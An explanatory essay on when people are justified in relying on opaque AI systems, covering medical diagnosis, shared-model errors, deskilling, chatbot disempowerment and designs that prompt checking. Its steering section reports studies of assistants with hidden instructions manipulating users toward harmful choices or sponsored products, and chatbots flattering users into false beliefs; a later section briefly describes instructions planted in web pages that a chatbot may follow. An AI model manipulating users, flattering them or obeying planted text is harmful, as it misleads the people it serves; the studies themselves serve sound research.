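Durán and Jongsma (2021), in *Who is afraid of black box algorithms?*, defend a view they call computational reliabilism, which holds that people are justified in believing a program's results if the program is a reliable process, meaning one that gives trustworthy results most of the time. On this view, doctors can use a program to calculate chemotherapy doses without following the calculation, as long as they have grounds for thinking the program is reliable.

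Durán and Jongsma take four kinds of grounds for trusting a program from earlier work on computer simulations. Developers can compare the program's output with known solutions and experimental data. They can check whether a result reflects the thing being modelled or only a quirk of the model. They can also look at how well such systems have worked in the past and ask experts to judge the system.

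Durán and Jongsma doubt that making a program transparent would help. If a second program explains the first, they argue, users have to take the second on faith instead. This is a good argument against explanations that software adds afterwards, but a weak one against a model simple enough to read directly. They also waver on transparency. They introduce computational reliabilism as a view that does not require it, but later call transparency "necessary, although not sufficient" for establishing that a program is reliable. In *Response to our reviewers*, they acknowledge that the most prominent worry their critics shared was whether their view is a good alternative to transparency.

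The philosopher Alex John London, quoted in Hatherley's *Limits of Trust in Medical AI*, also argues that anyone who wants people to trust a system must make its accuracy, relative to the alternatives, a central concern. London's *Groundhog Day for Medical Artificial Intelligence* adds that professionals routinely overestimate their own skill at diagnosis and prediction, and undervalue statistical methods that often do better. Doctors already use treatments they can't explain. They prescribed aspirin for decades before anyone knew how it relieved pain, and psychiatrists are still unsure why lithium steadies people's moods. Trials can show that a drug works without showing how, and on this view the same kind of evidence is enough for a program.

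Much then depends on the tests. Testers need cases that the developers did not use in training, and they need the right answers from another source. The program and the doctors must also judge the same cases, since a score of 92% on easy X-rays may be no better than 86% on hard ones. Hatherley cites a review that found only 14 articles comparing doctors and programs on the same test cases. Its search returned 31,587 articles, though most results of such a search are irrelevant.

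A system also has to be tested for the way it will be used. Caruana and colleagues (2015) described a neural network that predicted which pneumonia patients would die. It rated patients with asthma as safer than average because hospitals usually sent them straight to intensive care, where they did well. The prediction was right for patients who got that care, but a hospital that used it to decide who could go home would have endangered patients with asthma.

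Durán and Jongsma stress that even a reliable answer doesn't settle what to do. Suppose a program detects a raised risk of a dangerous infection in a premature baby. To keep the baby safe, some doctors would give antibiotics at once, while others would wait for symptoms because antibiotics have side effects. Both groups can believe the program and still have to weigh one harm against the other. In *We might be afraid of black-box algorithms*, Véliz, Prunkl and colleagues (2021) find some of Durán and Jongsma's arguments compelling but "still see reasons for fear", beginning with this gap between justified belief and justified action.

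### A patient unlike those in the test

Suppose the results of the X-ray test looked like this when someone separated them by type of machine:

| X-ray machine | Patients | Program right | Doctors right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed | 950 | 890 (94%) | 817 (86%) |
| Portable | 50 | 30 (60%) | 43 (86%) |
| Both | 1,000 | 920 (92%) | 860 (86%) |

The program is still better on average, but a patient X-rayed in bed with a portable machine should prefer the doctors. A hospital should too if it uses portable machines for more than about 23% of its patients.

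*Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (Rudin, 2018) describes a neural network that had picked up on the word "portable" in X-ray images. The word refers to the hospital's equipment, not the patient's lungs. But hospitals tend to use portable machines for patients who are too ill to move, so the word can help a program predict who is sick. Rudin warns that the accuracy of such a program can fall substantially when a hospital changes its equipment.

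Defenders of the reliability view can answer that hospitals should test programs on each group of patients and use them only for the groups on which they do well. This is sound advice, but it protects only patients in groups that someone thought to check, and small groups are hard to check. If the test had included five portable X-rays, a program that gets 60% of them right would still have had about a one in three chance of getting at least four right. Every patient also belongs to many groups at once, by age, illness and hospital, and nobody can test them all. Philosophers call this the reference class problem. Doctors face it too, since their patients often differ from the people in drug trials.

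A person may notice when a case is strange, though. According to Rudin, during the 2018 California wildfires Google displayed predictions from a company called BreezoMeter that rated the air quality as good, when several other models rated it as dangerous and people were finding ash on their cars. Outsiders never learned why the model failed, so unfamiliar conditions may not have been the cause. But anyone who saw the ash had reason to doubt the prediction, however accurate the model had been before.

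### Models that people can read

Rudin argues that for high-stakes decisions, developers should build models that people can understand instead of explaining opaque ones afterwards. She points out that if an explanation always matched the model, the model would be unnecessary, so any separate explanation must sometimes be wrong.

Her main example is COMPAS, a program that US courts have used to predict whether a defendant will be arrested again. It uses more than 130 factors, and its formula is a trade secret. On data from one Florida county, a model with three short rules was about as accurate. The three-rule model predicts an arrest within two years for men aged 18 to 20, for people aged 21 to 23 with two or three prior offences, and for anyone with more than three prior offences.

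Anyone can apply these rules and see what they leave out. A judge who uses COMPAS may not know that it leaves out the seriousness of the current crime, and so may not account for that separately. Long questionnaires also create more chances for mistakes. If clerks mistype 1% of entries at random, about 73% of forms with 130 entries will contain at least one error.

What follows for the X-ray program is less clear. It is opaque because it is too complicated to follow, whereas COMPAS is kept secret by its owner and, Rudin notes, would probably be readable if published. Rudin concedes that neural networks have brought major gains in analysing images and that interpretability is much harder to define there, but she thinks developers can build in some interpretability without losing accuracy.

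Rudin's proposed rule is also milder than her title. It would forbid an opaque model for certain high-stakes decisions only when a readable one performs equally well. She also suggests a weaker rule requiring organizations that introduce an opaque model to report how accurate readable ones are. A defender of the reliability view could accept both rules. The remaining disagreement is largely about how often a readable model can match an opaque one. Rudin says she has never come across a high-stakes problem that needed a fully opaque model, but her experience is mostly with records and tables, where simple models do well.

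The choice is harder when an opaque program is right 92% of the time and a readable one is right 90% of the time. The readable program may still be the better choice if doctors can see when it is going wrong and overrule it. But people can also misread a readable model. A doctor who saw a rule that lowered the risk score of patients with asthma might conclude that asthma protects people from pneumonia, when those patients had done better because they received intensive care.

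### Reasons people can contest

Another argument for readable models, based more on fairness than on accuracy, is that people affected by a decision are owed reasons they can dispute. A prisoner whose form lists four earlier offences instead of two can challenge the three-rule model's prediction by pointing to the mistake. With a secret score, he may not know that the number of offences mattered, or by how much.

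This argument is stronger for parole than for diagnosis. A patient who doubts the X-ray program can ask for another test, and neither side needs to know how the program works to learn from the result. A prisoner who is refused parole can't show from his cell that he would have stayed out of trouble, so he has little to dispute except the reasons for the refusal.

Patients have a similar complaint about treatment, where their values matter as well as the facts. Durán and Jongsma discuss the worry that a program might rank treatments by how much they lengthen life, and so override the preferences of patients who care more about avoiding suffering. They reply that the problem would be the lack of choice, and that the program could list several treatments for doctor and patient to discuss. This works if the patient knows how the program ranked the treatments. Its developers can disclose the ranking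 criterion even if nobody can follow the program's calculations.

### Relying without trusting

Some philosophers accept that people can reasonably rely on machines but, like the sociologists mentioned earlier, deny that people can trust them. The distinction goes back to Annette Baier (1986), for whom trust means relying on someone's good will and not only on their habits. Nguyen, in *Trust as an Unquestioning Attitude*, illustrates it with a colleague who walks past your door every day at five to noon, which you use as a signal to leave for class. If she doesn't come one day, you may be disappointed but can't blame her, whereas you would feel betrayed if she had promised to knock and didn't.

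Hatherley applies this to medicine. A patient who trusts a doctor expects her to care about what happens to him, and his trust places her under an obligation. A program has no good will or motives, so Hatherley compares trusting an AI to trusting the sun to rise. Blaming a program for a fatal mistake makes no sense, so people blame its designers, the doctor or the hospital.

Trust may not require good will. Nguyen cites Onora O'Neill's observation that people can trust a doctor for her professionalism without expecting any good will from her. But this example doesn't show that a program can be trusted, because a professional, unlike a program, has obligations and can be blamed for neglecting them.

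Hatherley's argument still doesn't show that the patient should ignore the program. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that trust is implausible, and therefore unwarranted, when the conditions it needs do not exist. Hatherley makes this kind of claim about machines but accepts that they can be reliable. Mainz, in *Medical AI*, responds by asking whether trust is the issue. It probably isn't for a patient deciding whether to take antibiotics. He needs to know how likely the program is to be right, whether or not his attitude towards it counts as trust.

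Hatherley's stronger point is that patients could lose the care of someone they depend on. If programs come to outperform doctors, doctors will be obliged to defer to them, and patients will depend on something that cannot care about them. But someone will still have to choose the program, check whether it suits the patient and discuss what to do with its answer. The patient can trust a doctor to do those things, and can feel betrayed if the doctor doesn't.

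Simion and Willard-Kyle argue that people are entitled by default to trust someone to do something if a norm in force requires that person to do it. They need positive evidence only if there is some reason for doubt. On this account, a patient could easily justify trusting a hospital to have tested its programs if the hospital has a duty to do so. Hardwig, by contrast, requires the layperson to have good reasons to think the expert has done the work.

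### Trust as not asking

Nguyen thinks people can trust objects in a fuller sense than relying on them. He defines trust as an attitude of not questioning that something will do its job. An experienced climber and a beginner rely equally on the same rope, but the experienced climber stops thinking about it and concentrates on the climb, while the beginner keeps worrying about it. After another driver hit Nguyen's car head-on, he relied on other drivers as much as before and thought no worse of them, but he could not stop questioning whether he was safe.

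A climber with this attitude is disposed both to accept that the rope will hold and to brush aside doubts about it. Strong evidence can still make the climber reconsider, but minor evidence doesn't. Nguyen thinks this is sensible for people with limited attention because it frees their minds for other things. He doesn't mean it to replace accounts like Baier's, since he thinks "trust" covers both attitudes.

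Nguyen's account describes well what happens when people defer to a machine. A doctor who has stopped wondering about the X-ray program has more time for her patients, and in most cases she loses nothing by it. But the same attitude could keep her from asking whether a portable X-ray is a special case. Calibrated trust should rise and fall with the evidence, whereas trust in Nguyen's sense is useful partly because small changes in the evidence don't affect it.

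One way to ease this conflict is to divide the work. Nguyen imagines a memory researcher who studies how fallible memory is in general but trusts her own memories in each case, such as what she had for breakfast. A hospital could similarly have one group audit the program regularly while its doctors accept most individual answers. The audits would need to cover the program as it now runs. Nguyen notes that climbers who wonder about an old rope care about what it has been through, not what its manufacturer intended.

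### How does a human specialist compare?

Patients rarely have direct evidence of a program's record. The man with the X-ray has probably not read the test and could not judge it if he had. At best, his doctor tells him that the program is good, and she may have heard it from the hospital, which relied on a published study. Hardwig allows for such chains, in which people check one expert by asking another. He also lists good reasons for a layperson to refuse to defer to an expert, such as when the expert has a stake in the outcome or is covering for colleagues. A patient who learns that only the manufacturer tested the program has such a reason, even if he can't find anything wrong with the test.

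Someone who asks a general chatbot about a cough usually has less reason to trust the answer than someone using a program tested for that one task. The results of a study of one program on one task don't apply to a chatbot that will answer anything. The user may have received many answers that seemed fine without ever learning which were wrong.

Patients seldom know a specialist's error rate, only that she has a degree and a job at the hospital. A program that reads X-rays may have the better record on paper, because testers can run it on 1,000 images in an afternoon and publish the score. But her training supports broader conclusions than a test score does. Someone who learned to read X-rays by studying lungs will probably cope with a new X-ray machine, whereas a program can earn a high score by reacting to a word in the corner of the image.

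The specialist also has colleagues who can assess her reasons. If they disagree with her about a shadow, the patient learns that the case is doubtful. Colleagues can't assess the program's reasons in that way, and a second hospital that uses the same program will repeat its mistakes. A specialist's stated reasons may not be her real ones, and Cadario and colleagues found that people overestimate how well they understand doctors' decisions. But the specialist's colleagues can still check whether the reasons she gives support the diagnosis.

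Finally, a specialist can be held responsible for her advice, and the risk of losing her licence gives her a motive to be careful that a program doesn't have. Rudin argues that the companies behind opaque models often lack this motive too, because they profit from selling predictions without necessarily answering for each one. Durán and Jongsma reply that doctors can take responsibility for a program as they already do for MRI scanners, which few of them fully understand. The comparison only partly holds, because a doctor can judge the scanner's image for herself, whereas the X-ray program interprets the image for her. It is still fair to hold her responsible for deciding when to use the program, provided someone has told her which patients it was tested on.

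## What are people exposed to when they defer to AI they cannot inspect?

Even people with good reason to follow a machine face risks that its average accuracy doesn't show. One mistake can affect many people at once. Whoever controls the machine can steer its advice, and outsiders can tamper with the data it uses. People who rely on it can lose the skill to check it, or hand over decisions that depend on their own values. Institutions can trust its output over the word of the people it implicates.

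Some of these harms have already happened. People went to prison because an institution trusted faulty accounting software, and some people have regretted sending messages that a chatbot wrote for them. After clinics introduced AI, doctors found fewer growths when they worked without it, though the cause is disputed. Most of the evidence on AI steering people comes from experiments in which participants had nothing real to lose.

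### One mistake, many users

Suppose ten employers each wrongly reject a well-qualified applicant 20% of the time. If they judge independently, the chance that all ten reject the same applicant is about one in ten million. If all ten use the same program, with the same error rate, the chance is one in five. Well-qualified applicants get two wrong rejections on average either way, but with a shared program, anyone wrongly rejected by one employer is rejected by all ten.

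Kleinberg and Raghavan (2021) formalized this problem, called algorithmic monoculture. According to *Monoculture Robust Learning* (2026), they showed that a shared scoring rule can look like the best choice to each decision-maker and still leave society worse off than noisier, independent judgements would. Many tasks also have equally accurate models that disagree about the same person. If employers all use the same model, which applicants they all reject may therefore depend on which model they happened to buy.

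Second opinions lose much of their value too. *Preference Optimization Drives Monoculture in LLM Prediction Markets* (2026) measured how far copies of the same language model make the same forecasting errors, and found an average correlation (ρ) of 0.68. The number of independent forecasters that n such copies are worth is

effective number = n / (1 + (n − 1) × ρ)

Errors by copies of the same model have a correlation of 0.68, so ten copies are worth about 1.4 independent forecasters. When ten copies traded in a simulated prediction market, the market's forecasts were correct 67.6% of the time, no better than a single copy's (70.2%). At 70% accuracy, this correlation means that when one copy gives someone a wrong answer, a second copy will also be wrong about 78% of the time, compared with 30% for an independent adviser with the same accuracy.

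Sharing a model does not explain all of that correlation, because independent experts also tend to miss the same hard questions. *The Subjectivity of Monoculture* (2026) argues that the amount of "excess" agreement depends on how one expects independent models to behave and on which models and questions one includes. Its estimates could nearly disappear when the analyst changed these choices. The forecasting test also had no human users, so it shows that copies err together but not that anyone was harmed.

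Shared errors are hard for users to notice because each user sees only one answer, and a colleague who asks the same system will probably get the same one. An employer who uses the system to screen applicants also never finds out how well the rejected applicants would have done.

Sharing a system also has advantages. A system that is more accurate than the advisers it replaces makes fewer mistakes in total, and a developer who finds a fault can fix it for everyone at once.

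### Steering by whoever controls the system

The company that runs a chatbot can give it instructions that users don't see. In experiments, such instructions have changed what people chose and what they said they believed.

In *Co-Writing with Opinionated Language Models Affects Users' Views* (2023), Jakesch, Bhat and colleagues asked 1,506 people to write a post about whether social media is good for society. Some wrote with an assistant the researchers had set up to argue for one side. The assistant shifted both the opinions people expressed in their posts and their answers in a survey afterwards. Most participants did not notice the bias, according to AIhub's *Writing with AI help can shift your opinions* (2023). Mor Naaman, one of the researchers, says people feel they are expressing their own thoughts with some help.

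The same group found similar shifts in attitude in two more experiments with 2,582 people (Williams-Ceci, Jakesch and colleagues, 2024, *Bias in AI Autocomplete Suggestions Leads to Attitude Shift on Societal Issues*). The topics included the death penalty and voting rights for felons (Science News, *AI auto-complete may subtly shape views on social issues*). According to Digital Watch's *Biased AI suggestions shift societal attitudes*, the suggestions influenced people more than ready-made arguments did, and warning people about the bias, before or after they wrote, did not prevent the shift.

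The researchers explain that people in effect write the biased view themselves, and that writing a view down can change what people think. This would explain why the warnings failed. A warning gives people a reason to distrust the assistant, but they may no longer think of the view as the assistant's.

It is less clear how much participants' opinions changed. They answered the survey after the writing task, and someone who has just argued for one side may stick to it to be consistent. When AIhub reported on the first experiment, the researchers were still studying how long the effect lasts.

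In *Human Decision-making is Susceptible to AI-driven Manipulation*, Sabour, Liu and colleagues (2025) tested whether an assistant with a hidden aim could change people's decisions. They gave 233 people imaginary problems about either money or emotions. Each problem had one good option and three harmful ones, such as buying a product with far more features than the person needed, or blaming oneself for a conflict. Participants rated the options before and after talking to an assistant. One assistant tried to help, another had hidden instructions to steer the user towards a harmful option, and a third had similar hidden instructions plus a list of psychological tactics.

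| | Helpful assistant | Hidden aim | Hidden aim and tactics |
|---|---|---|---|
| Money: switched to a harmful option | 28.3% | 61.4% | 59.6% |
| Money: switched to the best option | 31.7% | 5.3% | 4.4% |
| Emotions: switched to a harmful option | 12.8% | 42.3% | 41.5% |
| Emotions: switched to the best option | 28.2% | 11.7% | 13.0% |

The paper's summary gives slightly different figures for the first row (35.8% for the helpful assistant and 62.3% for the one with a hidden aim). By either set, the hidden aim roughly doubled harmful switches in decisions about money and more than tripled them in decisions about emotions. The tactics added almost nothing, so a company would not need expertise in persuasion to steer its users.

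Most participants found the steering assistants helpful, even the one that used tactics (79% of people who discussed money with it and 76% of those who discussed emotions). Among people who discussed money, 13% of those with the second assistant and 29% of those with the third mentioned signs of an ulterior motive. The researchers had not asked about motives, so more people may have been suspicious without mentioning it.

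Nobody spent real money or had a real quarrel, and in practice people might compare prices or ask a friend before acting on such advice. The helpful assistant's results also show what users stand to lose. It moved more than a quarter of people to the best option, but in the money problems nearly as many switched to a harmful one.

The obvious motive for steering users is advertising. *Just Ask for a Table* (2026) describes an earlier test of 23 language models, most of which recommended a sponsored flight at about twice the price when their instructions gently nudged them towards it. Users see the recommended flight, but not the instruction or the cheaper flight the answer left out. Asking for a table of the options reveals the cheaper flight, and the paper found that short user requests could largely defeat the nudge. The most effective request cut the rate of sponsored recommendations by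 a factor of 47 in ten open-source models, and to zero in two OpenAI models. But users have to suspect something before they think of asking, and the tests involved no real customers.

Labelling adverts in a chatbot's answers helps only people who notice the labels. In *Ads that Talk Back* (2024), people used a chatbot that worked adverts into its answers, and some of them were given a version with a label modelled on Google's sponsored search results. Of the people given the label, 27 noticed it and only 4 clicked on it for more information, while 29 did neither. Some people noticed the adverts themselves when a product kept coming up, and one complained that the chatbot had mentioned the same brand three times.

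### Tampering by outsiders

People who have no control over a system can still influence its answers if they can change what it reads. They might plant false claims in text that developers later use for training, or put misleading material on a web page or in a document that a chatbot consults while it answers. A language model receives the user's request and the page's text as one long input. Nothing in its design guarantees that it will treat the page only as information, so it may follow instructions written there.

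This kind of interference is hard to rule out in an opaque system, because nobody knows exactly which parts of the input affect the output. The program in Rudin's example picked up on the word "portable" by accident, but someone who knew of such a weakness could exploit it.

The user sees the finished answer and perhaps a list of sources. Most participants in Kim and colleagues' study never opened a source, and even a careful reader may miss text that a web page's author has hidden from visitors. Hidden instructions could do more damage when people let a system send messages or make purchases for them, because the system can then act on those instructions before anyone reads an answer.

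### Losing the skill needed to check

Checking a machine's advice takes skill, and people who rely on the machine get less practice. The best-known evidence comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor passes a camera through the bowel to look for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. AI programs mark suspected growths on the screen.

Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025) studied 19 experienced doctors at four Polish clinics that introduced AI for colonoscopy in late 2021 (*Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*). From then on, the clinics used AI for some examinations and not others, depending on the date. In the three months before AI was introduced, the doctors found at least one adenoma in 28.4% of 795 examinations. In the three months after, they found one in 22.4% of the 648 examinations they did without AI, a fall of 6.0 percentage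 points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5).

A doctor would hardly notice this drop, because nothing on the day of the examination reveals a missed growth, and each doctor did only about 34 unaided examinations in the second period. For an average doctor, the drop meant finding adenomas in about 8 of those patients instead of 10.

The study can't show that AI caused the fall, because other things changed at the same time. Poland suspended its national screening programme in January 2022, so the clinics took more patients from their waiting lists. They did 1,382 examinations in the second period, up from 795 in the first, and busier doctors may look less carefully. Budzyń and colleagues adjusted for patients' age and sex but had no data on how long the doctors spent looking.

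Their results for examinations with AI also raise doubts. Doctors using AI found adenomas in 25.3% of patients, fewer than they had previously found without it, although AI had raised detection by an average of 8.1 percentage points in 20 earlier randomized trials. Either the doctors had become so much less careful that the program couldn't make up for it, or something else lowered detection both with and without AI. The number of advanced adenomas, the more dangerous kind, hardly changed.

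Even if AI caused the fall, the doctors may not have lost any skill. They were still using AI on other days, and may have got used to waiting for its marks. Van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues (2025), in a letter responding to the study, suggest that doctors may shift their attention to tasks the program doesn't do, such as checking that they have seen the whole lining of the bowel. In their reply to the letters, Budzyń and colleagues describe their study as hypothesis-generating.

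*Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026) reports a Norwegian trial of how doctors perform after they stop using AI. The trial followed 13 doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies before, during and after a period of using AI. The table shows how often they found a polyp of at least 5 millimetres.

| | Before AI | With AI | After AI |
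|---|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced doctors | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |
| Experienced doctors | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |

AI helped inexperienced doctors while they had it. For both experienced and inexperienced doctors, the differences between the periods before and after AI could be due to chance. The inexperienced doctors' apparent gain almost disappears once the analysis accounts for differences between individual doctors, because the three who had found polyps least often before did few examinations afterwards. Pedersen and colleagues suggest that any harm may fade once doctors stop using AI. But their results for experienced doctors are compatible with a fall of about 5 points, not much less than the fall in Poland.

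People who have never had a skill may be at greater risk than experts. *Is AI making us stupid?* (Cash, Kelly and colleagues) describes an experiment by Bastani and colleagues (2025) in which high-school students practised a new kind of maths problem. Students with an AI that would solve the problems for them did better in practice than students without AI, but worse in a later test that everyone took without it. Students whose AI tutored them with questions instead of giving answers did no worse in the test than those who had practised without AI. Someone who never learns to solve such problems also has little basis for checking an AI's answers to them.

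For colonoscopy patients, the benefits may still outweigh the risk. Clinics that always use AI have less need for doctors who are good at working without it, although the program can also miss growths. But Budzyń and colleagues point out that trials comparing the same doctors with and without AI will exaggerate its benefit if regular use makes those doctors worse without it. AI also leads doctors to remove more harmless growths, and *Human-machine collaboration in colorectal cancer screening* reports a 39% increase for one common type.

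### Handing over personal decisions

Some questions, such as whether to leave a partner, have no single answer that is right for everyone. A person who defers to AI on such a question may end up acting on values that are not their own.

In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) looked for signs of disempowerment in 1.5 million conversations with the chatbot Claude from one week in December 2025. Two of the four researchers, Sharma and McCain, work for Anthropic, which makes Claude. The team considers people disempowered to the extent that their beliefs are false, their value judgements are not really their own, or their actions go against their values. Researchers can rarely tell what someone's values are from a transcript, so the team mostly rated conversations on their potential to disempower the user, from none to severe.

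| Potential for | What happens in the conversation | A severe case |
|---|---|---|
| Distorted beliefs | The user could come away with a false picture of reality | Replies confirm a delusion about a government plot |
| Distorted value judgements | The user hands moral judgements to the chatbot | The user trusts only the chatbot's ethical guidance |
| Distorted actions | The user hands over decisions or actions that depend on values | The user hands over many decisions in several areas of life |

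Severe potential for distorted beliefs appeared in 0.076% of conversations, or about one in 1,300. Sharma and colleagues calculate that a chatbot with 100 million conversations a day would have about 76,000 such conversations daily. The other two categories of severe potential were rarer, but each appeared in more than one conversation in 10,000. Moderate or severe potential of any kind appeared in about 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle, about 5% of those about health, and under 1% of those about software.

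In some conversations, users repeatedly asked an AI what to write to a romantic partner and seemed to send its replies word for word. The scripts came with emojis and instructions on how many hours to wait before sending.

The researchers also looked for signs of actual harm. They found that users had adopted or acted on false beliefs in 0.048% of conversations (about 720 of the 1.5 million) and had taken actions at odds with their values in 0.018% (about 270). Some users ended relationships or sent angry messages because of beliefs the chatbot had supported. Others regretted sending messages it had drafted, and one group of these complaints included the phrase "it wasn't me".

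People who have adopted a false belief usually don't know that something went wrong, unlike people who regret sending a message. In a separate sample of conversations that users had rated, those in which someone had adopted or acted on a false belief got a thumbs-up more often than average, while those with signs of regretted actions got one less often. The AI most often distorted beliefs through the flattery discussed earlier, by agreeing with what the user already thought. It rarely made things up.

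These percentages are rough. Claude models rated the conversations on a four-level scale, and over 95% of their ratings came within one level of a human's, but this measure counts a "moderate" rating as agreeing with a human's "severe". Small errors also matter a great deal because these cases are so rare. Wrongly flagging one harmless conversation in 2,000 would by itself produce a rate of 0.05%. The true rate could also be higher, because a first filter missed about a tenth of the relevant conversations, and the researchers could see regret only if the user returned to the same conversation and expressed it.

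The study also doesn't compare chatbots with other advisers, and people regret messages that their friends helped them write, too. Sharma and colleagues stress that deferring to someone is not harmful in itself. About a quarter of the heavily dependent users they identified had no working support from other people. A chatbot may be better than nothing for someone with nobody else to ask, but the study didn't measure whether users were better or worse off overall.

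The share of rated conversations with moderate or severe potential rose between late 2024 and late 2025. The researchers can't tell whether the chatbot changed, users became more willing to confide in it, or different people started giving ratings.

### When an institution believes the computer

Trusting a machine can harm people other than those who trusted it. In Britain, the Post Office relied on evidence from Horizon, an accounting system that made errors, to hold the people who ran its branches responsible for money that had apparently gone missing. Some had to repay small sums and others went to prison for crimes they had not committed, according to the Post Office Horizon IT Inquiry's *Volume 1 Rapid Read* (2025), and some died before they received compensation. Over 700 postmasters are seeking justice, according to *Volume 1 of the Post Office Horizon IT Inquiry's Report*, by the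 law firm Hodge Jones & Allen.

Sir Wyn Williams, who chairs the public inquiry, attributes the harm to "misplaced reliance upon the dependability and accuracy of Horizon" in *Sir Wyn's address after publishing Volume 1 of his final report*. But the Post Office had more reason to doubt the system than most people who overtrust a machine. Neighbourhood Retailer's *Official inquiry finds Post Office scandal had "disastrous impact on victims"* reports Williams's finding that senior and more junior employees knew, or at least should have known, that Horizon could make errors. The Post Office's chair, Nigel Railton, admits in *We apologise unreservedly* that it did not listen to postmasters.

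An institution that relies on a system that is nearly always right can still accuse mostly innocent people. Suppose, as an invented example, that 10,000 branches use accounting software that shows a false shortfall at 0.5% of honest branches each year. Suppose also that 20 postmasters really are stealing, and the software catches them all. It will then report about 70 shortfalls, of which fewer than three in ten will be real, and about 50 of the accused will be innocent. A manager who thinks an accused postmaster is almost certainly guilty because the software is right about 99.5% of branches has confused its accuracy across all branches with its accuracy when it reports a shortfall.

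The manager may never discover the mistake, because an innocent postmaster and a thief will both say that the computer is wrong. If the institution treats every denial as a lie, it discards the evidence that could have revealed the fault. Each postmaster sees only one branch's accounts and can't tell that the same thing is happening elsewhere.

Horizon was ordinary software with no AI in it. Engineers wrote it step by step and could, in principle, trace an error to its cause. That did not protect the postmasters, who could not inspect the system themselves and depended on an organization that would not listen to them. A person accused on the evidence of a neural network could be in a worse position, because even a willing developer might be unable to find out why the network produced that evidence.

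## What makes people check, and what do developers and laws require?

Designers have tried to make people check a machine's advice by slowing them down, asking for their own answer first, and giving them reasons to doubt what they read. Such measures are easy to overrate, because anything that makes people ignore a machine will reduce how much wrong advice they follow, but also how much right advice. A good measure makes people more selective about which advice they follow, as money and feedback together did in Shaw and Nave's puzzles.

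### Slowing people down

Doctors use checklists and "diagnostic time-outs" to interrupt their first impressions. Researchers call such devices cognitive forcing, and *To Trust or to Think* (Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos, 2021) applied the idea to AI advice. For each photograph of a meal, its 199 online participants picked the ingredient highest in carbohydrates and a low-carbohydrate replacement with a similar flavour, each from a list of about ten. A simulated AI suggested replacements, with figures for the carbohydrates saved and the similarity in flavour. On a quarter of the questions, it suggested replacing an ingredient that wasn't the main source of carbohydrates.

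In the ordinary designs, the suggestion and its explanation appeared immediately. In the forcing designs, people had to click a button to see them, wait 30 seconds for them, or answer before seeing them and then revise.

| | No AI | AI, ordinary designs | AI, forcing designs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Picked the right ingredient, all questions | 42% | 56% | 57% |
| Picked the right ingredient when the AI was wrong | 49% | 8% | 27% |
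| Picked the AI's ingredient when it was wrong | – | 64% | 48% |
| Got both choices right, all questions | 17% | 35% | 33% |

When the AI was wrong, people using the forcing designs chose the right ingredient more than three times as often, although people without AI still did much better on those questions. For the full decision, which included choosing a replacement, the forcing designs did not significantly reduce how often people followed the AI's wrong suggestion (26% versus 30%).

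Overall accuracy hardly changed. The AI was wrong on a quarter of the questions, so the averages imply that when it was right, people picked the right ingredient about 72% of the time with the ordinary designs and 67% with the forcing designs. The researchers did not test this difference, and it may be due to chance. If it is real, forcing would lower overall accuracy with a better AI. If the AI were right 95% of the time, people would gain about 1 percentage point from catching its errors and lose almost 5 from rejecting its good suggestions.

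Raees and Papangelis list cognitive forcing among the methods that help people rely on AI appropriately. Buçinca's results support this for cases where the AI's advice was wrong, but not for all the answers taken together.

The design with the wait adds 30 seconds to every decision. Participants rated the forcing designs as more complex (2.95 out of 5, against 2.64), but they did not find them significantly harder to work with, less trustworthy or less appealing. The people who liked and trusted their system most tended to do worst when it was wrong.

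Forcing may also help some people more than others. Buçinca and colleagues asked participants how much they enjoy thinking hard. When the AI was wrong, those who enjoy it got both choices right 11% of the time with forcing and 2% without. The others did so 6% of the time with forcing and 3% without, a difference that could be chance. But both groups improved by similar amounts at picking the ingredient, so the evidence that forcing helps one group more is weak. *AI Watchdog* (2026) cites an experiment with 373 people in which three forcing designs failed to reduce the bias that AI recommendations caused when people judged whether psychiatric patients would become violent. The designs failed particularly among people who do not enjoy thinking hard.

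### Answering before seeing the advice

Asking users for their own answer first is perhaps the most obviously appealing of the forcing designs, because people who have already formed a view should notice when the machine contradicts it. Some earlier research supports this, including the finding that doctors and laypeople deferred more to an AI if they saw its suggestion first.

Spillner, Ringe and colleagues (2026), in *Not All Trust is the Same*, found the opposite. Their 298 participants imagined working in a university's student support office and predicted whether each of 15 students would graduate or drop out, using grades, exam records and family background. The AI was wrong about four of the students. About half the participants saw its prediction immediately. The rest first answered alone, then saw the prediction and answered again.

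The odds of agreeing with a wrong prediction were about 1.6 times as high for people who answered before seeing it as for people who saw it from the start. If half of those who saw it from the start agreed with it, about 61% of those who answered first would too. Those who answered first also took longer, 16.4 minutes on average instead of 13.8.

Spillner and colleagues suggest that people who had already spent time on a case were more open to the AI's view. Alternatively, some people may have made the same mistake as the AI in their first answer and then taken its agreement as confirmation, whereas someone who saw the prediction immediately might have looked for evidence against it. The result rests on the same four errors for everybody, nobody learned during the task which answers were right, and no real student's future depended on them. The result is a good reason not to assume that answering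 first protects people, but it is weak evidence that answering first usually harms them. Spillner and colleagues cite an experiment in which veterinary radiologists who answered first agreed with the AI less.

*AI‑augmented decision‑making in face matching* (Kokje, Lermer and colleagues, 2026) shows more clearly how agreement can hide an error. Participants judged whether two photographs showed the same man, as a border guard does with a passport. They had advice from a real face-recognition program that was right 92.5% of the time. In one of three experiments, 86 people sometimes saw the program's answer along with the photographs. At other times they answered first and saw the program's answer only if it disagreed with theirs. The results below are for 1,000 pairs of photographs.

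| | Advice shown with the photographs | Advice shown only after a disagreement |
|---|---|---|
| Program right, person's final answer wrong | 56 | 40 |
| Program wrong, person's final answer the same | 21 | 28 |
| Right final answers | 923 | 932 |

Showing people a program's advice only when their own answer differed from it led them to use more of its right answers, but also to end up with more of its wrong ones. In 19 of the 28 shared errors, the person had made the same mistake as the program, so no advice appeared. The researchers had told participants how the system worked, so they knew that seeing no advice meant their answer matched the program's.

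This complicates the researchers' conclusion that delaying or withholding advice reduces overreliance but makes people reject more good advice. In this experiment, that is true only of the cases where advice appeared. Since it appeared only when people had already given a different answer, they were bound to agree with it less often. Overall accuracy did not differ significantly between the two arrangements, and people were more accurate with either one than without the program.

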